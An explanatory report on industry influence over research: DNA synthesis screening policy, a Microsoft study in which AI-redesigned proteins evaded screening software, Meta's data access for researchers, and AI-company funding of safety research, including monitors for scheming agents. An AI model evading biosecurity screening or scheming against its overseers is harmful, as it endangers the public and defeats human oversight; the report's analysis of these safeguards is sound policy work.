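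| Measure | Who must follow it | How anyone checks that suppliers screen |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium protocol, 2009 | Member companies | Companies show that they can screen when they join, with no required retest |
| Health department guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | No required check |
| White House framework, 2024 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Suppliers state that they screen |
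| National policy, 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies the software and tests suppliers |

Under the new policy, suppliers must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

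The new US rules on synthetic DNA do not cover companies and laboratories that use only private money. A future president can change the rules, and NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure whether NIST would get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening only one of many measures and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Two bipartisan bills on screening are before Congress, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into one law that covers every supplier.

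Neither Britain nor the European Union had a screening mandate in effect by June 2026. The British government had named mandatory screening a priority in 2025. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would mostly loosen regulation of the industry, but it includes screening as a security measure.

### The Microsoft study

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI and biology with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and David Baker of the University of Washington. Working on computers, they found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA companies' screening software failed to recognise them. The Tech (2025) reports that the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council brought their paper to the workshop and advised them not to distribute it.

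The researchers kept the flaw confidential. For ten months, Microsoft worked with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and officials to test and correct the screening software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* compares this to cybersecurity, where people who discover a flaw often keep it secret until others have installed a fix. *Science* published the study in October 2025, about two years after the project began. By then, according to Microsoft, suppliers around the world had adopted the corrections. The journal's summary, which appears on Horvitz's page *The Paraphrase Project*, says that the updated software was much better at flagging the altered proteins.

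The gap may have been less dangerous than it sounds. When scientists made a few harmless proteins that AI had redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. IFP's paper therefore treats persuading companies to screen at all as more urgent than defending the software against AI. However, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that more capable AI systems may already have made many current screening methods inadequate without further updates.

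Publishing the study raised a second problem, because other scientists could not check it without data and software that might help someone misuse the discovery. Microsoft consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, who disagreed about how much to release. It settled on managed access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of experts decides whether to grant access. The material is sorted into tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign agreements that require confidentiality. IBBIS can release material more widely if the risk falls, and must hand it to another trusted organisation if it closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely.

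A permanent endowment means IBBIS does not need Microsoft's continued approval to fund next year's work. Its independence from the study is less clear. Tessa Alexanian, one of the study's 12 authors, spent several years building an open-source screening tool for IBBIS, so a critic who wants to recheck the results must apply to an organisation with ties to the people who produced them. IBBIS could reassure critics by keeping the study's authors off its committee, as the Health Effects Institute did with the original researchers in the Six Cities reanalysis, and by publishing how many requests the committee refuses and why.

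It is also unclear who should decide that a result is too dangerous to publish. At a National Academies workshop, Diggans, a co-author of the study, called for "more formal norms" on what counts as a significant hazard. Without them, a company could call a finding dangerous when it is merely embarrassing. Microsoft had little reason to do that here, because the flaw was in other companies' screening software. A company that found a similar danger in its own product would have more reason to delay disclosing it for a long time.

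### How many companies screen, and how well

Most DNA orders probably get some kind of screening. Technology Networks' *IDT Presents at Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues* puts the consortium's share of world gene synthesis capacity at about 80%. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a more recent expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened.

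The share of companies that screen may be much lower than the share of orders screened, because a few large companies handle most orders. The consortium had 23 members in 2022, about 12% of the roughly 200 companies that IFP's paper counts, though some non-members screen too. The share of companies matters more for preventing an attack, because a dishonest customer can choose a company that doesn't screen.

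Suppose that such a customer picks a company at random. If 80% of companies screen and their checks catch 90% of dangerous orders, the chance of stopping the order is

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

If only 20% of companies screen equally well, the chance falls to 18%. Sentinel Bio's own model also accounts for repeated attempts, reports to the police, and people deterred by the risk of being caught. In that model, screening achieves very little when few companies do it, but the benefit rises quickly once more than 50% or 60% take part. In its paper, IFP therefore sets a target of more than 80% of companies by 2030, and doubts that voluntary schemes will reach it.

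Independent tests suggest that the checks are also unreliable. A 2025 study indicated that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, but its methods were hotly disputed. Researchers have run at least three other tests and kept the results private to avoid revealing weaknesses. Sentinel Bio's staff helped with one and reviewed the evidence from the other two. They report that some companies that claim to screen orders do not do it well enough.

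Sentinel Bio funds screening tools and campaigns for mandatory screening, so it is not a neutral judge of tests that nobody else can read. Still, industry and government helped develop the tests, and the results are consistent with the published study's general finding. The secrecy serves a purpose, because naming the companies that failed would show attackers where to order, although it would also help honest buyers avoid those companies. A government tester could resolve much of this by giving each company its own results and publishing only the totals. NIST's new role would allow that, if the agency has the money to do the testing.

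### Why careful companies want rules for their rivals

A company that screens orders pays for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. Suppose two companies each charge $100 an order and make a profit of $8, and screening costs $5 an order. If one company screens and keeps its price, its profit falls to $3. If it raises its price to $105, some customers will go to the other company. If the law requires both companies to screen, both can charge $105, and neither loses customers to the other by screening.

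Lawsuits are unlikely to correct this, because investigators may be unable to trace misused DNA to its manufacturer without good records. Companies do have some reason to screen even without a law. Hovde and colleagues report that industry representatives fear a near miss could ruin the whole industry's reputation. But the damage would fall equally on careful and careless companies, so this fear gives each company a stronger reason to want its rivals to screen than to spend more on its own screening.

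The companies' public positions fit this reasoning. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market. In June 2026, leaders of DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies' signatures are better evidence of commitment than the AI companies', because the law would bind the DNA companies. The AI companies were asking for rules on another industry, though those rules might also reduce the harm people could do with their models.

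Buyers can also push companies to improve their screening. At least one German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US research grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American purchasing rules could spread screening to other countries without a treaty. These rules would have little effect on suppliers whose customers never receive American grants.

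One objection to a screening mandate is that it would help established companies keep out new ones. If certification and staff cost $100,000 a year, a company that fills 500,000 orders a year would pay 20 cents an order, while one that fills 2,000 would pay $50. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the main challenges for screening policy. Hovde and colleagues, two of whom work for an advocacy group, reply that capture is unlikely in this market. Four large companies compete fiercely for bulk orders, and dozens of smaller ones sell specialised DNA that is hard to make, so screening is a small part of their costs. They add that free software is available and that regulators could accept simpler paperwork from small firms that already work closely with each customer.

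This answer works well for the specialised firms but less well for a start-up that wants to sell cheap DNA in bulk. Hovde and colleagues expect screening to be more cost-effective in the United States because larger companies can spread fixed costs over more orders. If small companies were exempt, as they are under the American nanomaterials rule, dishonest customers might seek them out. Governments could instead pay for shared tools, or let customers prove their identity once for all suppliers.

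Clearer rules might even save companies money. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said that the biggest cost of screening was not knowing how much was enough. A British analysis estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent and a net benefit of £150 million a year, which implies annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. The benefits depend on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how far screening would reduce that chance, which nobody can measure directly. But the policy would still pay for itself even if the analysis had overstated the benefits more than threefold.

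Self-interest does not make the companies' request wrong, or a case of regulatory capture, if the resulting rule serves the public. A mandate that only certified what the largest suppliers already do would deserve suspicion, but one that included surprise tests those suppliers could fail would be harder to explain as a way of protecting their market share. The rule would also have to change as the technology does. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. Companies that had paid for certified systems, and whose competitors had to pay for them too, might be slower to agree to that change.

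## Social media: companies that control researchers' data

The effects of social media are much harder to measure from outside than those of air pollution, because every user sees different posts and only the company has a full record of who saw what. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has twice shared such data with academics on a large scale. It supplied a faulty dataset the first time and changed the platform during an experiment the second time.

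Outsiders can survey users and collect public posts on their own, but these methods do not show what each person saw. Tucker and Allen, in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, discuss a study by Piccardi and colleagues that re-ordered people's feeds without the platform's cooperation. The study found that moving hostile partisan posts up or down changed how people felt about the other party. But this method cannot recover what people saw in the past, or show what happens when a company changes the feed for everyone.

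### Social Science One

Social media companies gave researchers fairly generous access to data in the mid-2010s. Most restricted it after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when journalists revealed that a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. That year Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promoted a plan to share data with academics through Social Science One. The scholars Gary King and Nate Persily had founded the organization to arrange partnerships between companies and universities.

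Researchers waited almost two years for Facebook's data on how people interacted with links. The company restricted access to protect users' privacy, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that it gave less-restricted data to private companies for free. Some researchers suspected that Facebook mainly wanted good publicity and less political pressure.

Academics then used the data for about two years in many studies of false and misleading information, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). A few weeks after Jennifer Allen and colleagues published one such study, Facebook announced on 10 September 2021 that the US data contained a major error. In an addendum to the study, Allen and colleagues explain that Facebook had accidentally left out people with no detectable political leaning, who made up roughly half of its US users.

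Losing a random half of such a large dataset would have mattered little, but the missing users probably differed from the rest. Suppose that half of users are politically engaged, that both halves view the same amount of news, and that untrustworthy sites supply 6% of what the engaged half views and 2% of what the other half views. The true share is 4%, but data without the less engaged half would show 6%.

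Facebook invited Allen and colleagues to redo their analysis with corrected data, and its own staff separately got the same updated results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that the error was deliberate, but they point out that researchers had no other data to check Facebook's against. The team that rechecked the Six Cities study could also use government records.

### The 2020 election studies

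In 2020 Meta and a group of academics set out to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. King and Persily recommended two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who then invited other members of Social Science One, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed about 350 online meetings to judge whether the academics stayed independent. He described the arrangements in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

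| Matter | Meta's part | The academics' part |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Paid for the study | Took no money from Meta |
| Design | Could refuse on privacy or legal grounds, and refused to test newly invented features | Controlled the design within those limits |
| Data and analysis | Kept the raw user data and ran the analyses | Set the analysis plan and checked the code |
| Publication | Supplied co-authors but could not block results | Had the final say over the text |

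The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In one experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen users a feed in reverse chronological order and compared them with users who kept Facebook's usual algorithm. According to *Context matters in social media*, a *Science* editorial by Thorp and Vinson (2024), the chronological feed led people to spend less time on the site but barely changed their political attitudes.

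*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid some people $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, and paid a control group $25 to stay off for one week. People who left Facebook took part less in politics, mainly online, and knew less about recent news. Their dislike of the other party fell by 0.031 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This effect is small, but it equals about 18 months of the average growth in such dislike among Americans since 1978.

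A later paper from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), describes an experiment that reduced how much people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months. It found no measurable effect on their attitudes.

These results count against the idea that a few weeks of Facebook use, or one feature of the feed, makes individual voters much more hostile to the other party. They are weaker evidence about the effects of many years' use, or of a whole society using the platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare someone who leaves social media for a few weeks to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. Wagner thought that an election campaign was probably the hardest time to find a fall in polarization.

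Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not think other companies and universities should copy the arrangement. He called it "independence by permission", because the academics could do only what Meta allowed. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew. In one case, Meta refused to give academics data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* accepted their paper, a Meta researcher told them the work could have included network data.

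Meta also influenced which papers came first. Its researchers expected the experiments to show small effects and recommended finishing them early. Finishing them early helped Meta's reputation, but the experiments were also easier to analyse, and leading journals favour them. Wagner could not tell which reason mattered more.

The academics had more success keeping Meta's publicity separate from the research. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that little evidence showed that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Meta wanted to release this statement before the papers, but held it back when the academics objected. Both Wagner and *Science* thought Clegg claimed more than the studies showed, and Wagner added that no serious researcher had called social media the sole cause.

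### The changes during the experiment

The experiment on chronological feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. During that time, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, partly to stop false claims of election fraud from spreading. The 2023 paper on the experiment did not report these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

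The original paper reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% around the time of the changes. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share was 59.1. If the temporary changes had lowered it by 24% throughout the experiment, its normal level would have been

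59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78,

and the normal gap would have been about 22%. But the fall in untrustworthy views began on 3 November, so it covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Allowing for that gives a normal gap of about 32%. The algorithm would still have filtered out some untrustworthy content, but less than the paper suggested. Even this is uncertain, because the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently and there may have been more misinformation than usual around the election.

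Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions and had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Wagner confirmed that Facebook had announced changes publicly, but said the researchers had not discussed them much. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the researchers stood by their conclusions. They had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. The editor of *Science* decided the paper needed no correction, but published an editorial to inform readers of the problem.

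Bak-Coleman and colleagues liken the changes to fitting air filters on factories only while someone measures their pollution. The comparison describes the effect on the experiment well, but it may mislead readers about Meta's motive. The company had an obvious reason to calm its platform after a disputed election, whether or not anyone was studying it.

The academics had preregistered their study, meaning they published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to change their methods to get a result they like, but it cannot stop a company from changing the product. Little is still known about most of the 63 changes. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, found descriptions of only 12, in a leaked congressional memo that he had helped to write. Some of them ended within weeks and returned after the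 attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. If companies published a dated log of major changes, researchers could account for them in their analyses.

### How companies can influence the evidence

A company can also influence what the public learns by deciding whether to publish its own employees' research. Meta's employees constantly study its users and may be the first to notice a harm, but they usually need permission to publish. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health. Four other Meta staff later gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its virtual-reality products. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that companies have hidden much more research, but outsiders cannot verify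 this.

Publishing only successes has a similar effect. In 2023 Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. The ban came during a surge in hate speech that later faded on other platforms too, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on failed attempts to reduce hate speech. Without such research, readers cannot tell whether banning accounts was the first method the company tried or the only one that seemed to work.

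Companies can also choose which outside researchers and questions to support, so industrial selection can occur here as it did in medicine. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or helped with research on labels and other "nudges" that discourage users from sharing false posts. The nudges may be useful, but this research draws attention to users' behaviour and away from how companies design their feeds.

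In a more recent pilot with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, Meta agreed to share data on teenagers with four laboratories. A Meta vice president said the company wanted to help scientists understand well-being while respecting users' privacy. The laboratories cannot ask what posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own staff had found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. Teenagers' privacy is a good reason for care, but outsiders cannot follow up that finding without studying content.

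Choices about statistics can also tilt the evidence. Scientists often report a p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that a Facebook study of well-being counted benefits as significant when p was below 0.1. Allcott and colleagues used a much stricter standard for votes. They scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0, and found that leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026. This would happen if 1.3% of Trump's voters switched to Biden, or if 2.6% of them did not vote. The p-value was 0.015 before correction for the number of tests and 0.076 after, above the threshold of 0.05, so they reported the effect as not significant.

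The correction was proper. Allcott and colleagues tested eight main outcomes on two platforms, or 16 in all. If the platforms had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%.

Researchers who ignored this could test many outcomes and announce whichever happened to look impressive. Allcott and colleagues chose their threshold before they had the data, and they mentioned the possible effect on votes in the paper's summary.

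Different standards can still mislead people who read many studies. Suppose a platform has one benefit and one harm of equal size, each twice the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the study). A study that requires p below 0.1 will detect the benefit about 64% of the time. Another study, in which a correction lowers the threshold to 0.01, will detect the harm only about 28% of the time. Someone who counted significant results would conclude that benefits were more common. The well-being study appeared 14 years before the voting study and had different authors, so the contrast is not evidence of a plan. But readers should look at the likely range of an effect as well as whether it was significant. For votes, the 95% confidence interval was −0.046 to −0.005, which is consistent with anything from a negligible effect to one large enough to matter in a close election.

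Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest several remedies beyond better disclosure by academics. Governments could make companies release internal research after a set time, though companies might respond by doing less of it. A milder rule would make companies disclose only which experiments they ran, so that outsiders could ask about any without published results. Independent boards could decide who gets access to sensitive data in secure facilities. Governments could also pay for more research. US federal grants for research on misinformation totalled $267 million over four years, while Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024 alone, although much of that probably went on products.

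### Lost tools and the European right to data

Companies have withdrawn much of the data access they once gave voluntarily. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers and journalists used to follow how public posts spread. In a letter that year, Senator Markey complained that Meta was also not repeating its election project. X, formerly Twitter, ended affordable access for academics and told some of them to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. It also sued a campaign group that had used automatically collected posts to report a rise in hate speech. Researchers who keep their access must often delete from their data any post the company removes, so they will tend to underestimate how much harmful content people saw.

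The European Union has responded by making access a legal right. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, public health, public security and children. They must also give researchers data to study these risks. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

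Researchers can ask a company directly for public data. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need the data to study a systemic risk. The regulator in the company's home country then sends the company a formal request. The company can suggest how to provide the data, but the regulator decides, under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex. The company therefore loses the most important power Meta had in the 2020 project, which was to choose who studied it and which questions they asked.

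Researchers could start requesting internal data in October 2025. By May 2026 they had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet received data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). A European Commission official said that the process was improving and that regulators were getting closer to granting access. One team applied for TikTok data on the first day. In February 2026 the regulator in Ireland, where TikTok has its European base, replied that the application had failed five of seven conditions, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Two of the team had earlier joined a pilot that discussed how the procedure should work, so less experienced applicants may find it harder still. Strict checks have a purpose, since Cambridge Analytica got its data through an app that a university researcher had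 built.

The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. It found that X had set narrow eligibility rules, delayed applications, imposed tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting posts automatically. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, under the decision companies cannot restrict research through high prices or ban automated collection in their contracts. The Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules and in July 2026 approved X's plan to comply. X's owner, Elon Musk, is trying to overturn the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will support him in court. A legal right is harder for a company to withdraw than a voluntary project, but it depends on regulators and courts continuing to enforce it.

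In August 2026 the Commission extended the special duties to ChatGPT. Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI services. Researchers should now be able to request data from OpenAI, for example on what ChatGPT tells people about elections. The Act covers risks from services the public uses, so it is unlikely to help anyone study a model that a company is still testing or uses only internally.

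## AI companies' money and computing power for outside safety research

Researchers who have a right to a company's data also need money and computing power to study it. Since October 2023 AI companies have paid into two funds for outside safety research, and in October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth several times as much as both funds together. These contributions are small compared with what philanthropists now give, and tiny compared with what the companies spend on their own computing.

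### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association meant to advance the science of AI safety and security. In October 2023 the four companies and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the philanthropic donors as Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. Even if the companies had supplied all the money, they would have given an average of only about $2.5 million each.

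The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first, which put an independent organisation between the companies and researchers who might criticise them. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. This does not look like an attempt by the companies to gain control, since Meridian was ending all its operations, but an association of AI companies now manages money for research on its members' products. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, bars its core industry funders from the committee that picks projects.

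In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum named 11 new grantees in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They shared more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. The fund had invited proposals a year earlier, while Meridian was still in charge, and received over 100. The Forum called the review process rigorous but did not name the reviewers. It plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", and will presumably decide itself which bottlenecks are urgent.

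About half of the 11 projects deal with biological threats or cyberattacks. The grants only partly support the worry that companies will fund research on misuse but not on control of their own models. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly works against its instructions. Misuse is also a serious danger, and a fund of this size could reasonably concentrate on it. An outsider would need the list of rejected proposals to find out whether the companies' interests influenced the selection.

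The fund has paid for tests that any developer can use. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025) describes a test from the non-profit SecureBio with 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with photographs or microscope images. A model that answers them well could help a vaccine scientist, but also someone trying to make a weapon. The test is available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academics. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but was waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

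The Forum and Sentinel Bio also paid for a laboratory study in which novices attempted a multi-step biological procedure. One group could use a leading AI model and the other had only the internet. This seems to be the trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier, which had mixed results. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the results and decide when to release them. Such a board is a better judge of what to keep secret than a company that would prefer a reassuring result, though readers cannot tell whether the board withheld anything.

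### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, launched a larger fund, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025. It pays for research on how to make AI systems follow people's intentions and stay under human control. The fund started with over £15 million from backers including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain and Canada. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the support also included up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

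By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, about a fifth of the total and almost half of the new money. Microsoft joined at the same time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives no separate figures for Microsoft, Anthropic or Amazon, so the companies' combined share is unclear.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in 13. Staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions. If the institute kept to this schedule, it had to assess over 160 short applications each working day, and hurried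 reviewers may be more inclined to trust well-known applicants than unfamiliar ideas.

A seven-member advisory board guides the fund's direction. Its members, listed in the government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, include Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. Another member, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. The reviewers and the moderation board assessed the proposals, so these ties don't show that an adviser steered money to a friend or away from a critic. But alignment research is a small field in which the same people often advise, apply and work with companies. The fund could address these overlapping roles by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

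OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million gift did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The money let the fund support more of the projects that had already passed review, and a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helped to administer it.

OpenAI therefore did not choose the projects, as arm's-length funding requires. It is less clear whether donors can oversee the work or control publication, because the fund's rules may vary between donors. The British science and technology department, DSIT, has a standard agreement for the projects it funds itself, but projects funded by other coalition members may have separate agreements with different terms. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* adds that coalition funders may consider applications for more than the usual limit of £1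 million, which suggests that some donors can look at proposals individually. One grantee could therefore have stronger or weaker protection from donor control than another in the same programme. Publishing every donor's agreement would show whether the protections differ.

The research addresses the central danger more directly than most of the AI Safety Fund's grants do. According to *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute wants to know how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to build systems that do not try to. LawZero, for example, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can follow. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. A Stanford team is working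 on training methods whose results are easier to predict.

OpenAI argues that outsiders are especially useful for ideas like these, which may not fit any company's plans. There is a good statistical reason to agree. Suppose that a company's approach to alignment has a 30% chance of failing, that an outside approach has the same chance, and that either would be enough on its own. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

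0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

If both rely on the same mistaken assumption, they may fail together, and the chance stays close to 30%. A company that pays outsiders to repeat its own line of research therefore gets much less protection for its money, even if the outsiders do excellent work.

In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants that summer. The UK AI Security Institute later wrote on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The fund had almost doubled in seven months before it stopped taking applications. This is a problem for mathematicians and economists thinking of moving into the field, because a single grant of a year or two is a weak reason to change careers.

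### Gifts from single companies

In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to an international network that studies AI's effects on children. This is not research on extreme risk, but the research teams control their own conclusions, and the findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). A publication rule like this would have stopped the tobacco companies from withholding studies they had paid for. OpenAI did not name the teams, explain how they would divide the money or give a timetable.

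OpenAI promised not to influence who gets the money it gave to the Alignment Project. When it funded research on children, it instead promised that the teams would control their conclusions and that even unwelcome results would be made public. A company could easily make both promises with every gift. It could also promise data, since a team studying how a chatbot affects teenagers needs to see what the chatbot tells them, and outside researchers can't buy that access with $2 million.

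Nvidia's pledge is much larger, at $250 million over five years, but consists entirely of computing power. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reports that the company had not yet chosen the providers or agreed on the technical design or commercial terms. Most of the computing power is meant for the wider British safety research community, and some for groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, reports that a week later Imperial had not said which projects would benefit.

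Computing power is useful to safety researchers, who often need to train or run many models for one experiment, but its value is hard to state in dollars. Suppose a cloud company charges $4 for an hour on a chip, running an otherwise idle chip costs it $1, and a university would pay $2. If the company donates a million hours, it can announce a $4 million gift that costs it $1 million and is worth $2 million to the university. If every chip is busy, the gift costs much more, because the company has to turn away customers who would have paid $4 an hour. To compare Nvidia's pledge with a cash grant, readers need to know how the company arrived at $250 million, which it could explain when it signs the contracts.

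Nvidia also has a commercial interest in how researchers use the gift. Its cloud partners will supply the computing time, on Nvidia chips. Dina reports that the work will cover the security of AI agents and of models that anyone can download, using Nvidia's OpenShell runtime and Sentry reference design. The research may well make those products safer, which would benefit both the public and Nvidia. It would be less useful to the public if researchers could not publish a serious flaw in OpenShell, or if nobody had computing time to test a rival's design. A contract could address both problems by protecting the right to publish and letting researchers choose their own software.

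A grant of computing time cannot pay researchers' salaries. A laboratory with two researchers and a million hours of computing time may be no better off than one with four researchers and half a million hours.

### How large the gifts are

The biggest funder of outside work on AI safety is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The table compares these amounts with the companies' gifts, converting pounds to dollars at the rate OpenAI used for its own gift.

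| Source of support | Amount | Conditions or period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, all donors | Over $10 million | Since October 2023 |
| Alignment Project, all donors | £27 million (about $36 million) | Since July 2025 |
| Nvidia's British pledge | $250 million in computing power | Over five years, not yet under contract |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million | $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs |
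| Coefficient Giving's AI safety work | Over $1 billion | Expected for 2026 |

Resolution is a new non-profit that will use AI systems to help develop and test theories of alignment. Its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is more than three times the size of the two pooled funds combined. The grant took six weeks to arrange, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

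Large, fast grants suit a field in which models change every few months, but they involve less outside review. A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The Alignment Project, by contrast, used two stages of assessment and announced its awards five months after its deadline. If Coefficient Giving's staff have a blind spot, much of the field may come to share it, even without any company's influence. Industrial selection works in a similar way, but the funder has a commercial interest.

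The companies' spending on computing is on another scale. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had made $900.9 billion of computing commitments stretching to 2045. Spread evenly over 19 years, that is about $47 billion a year, or

$47 billion / 8,760 hours ≈ $5.4 million an hour.

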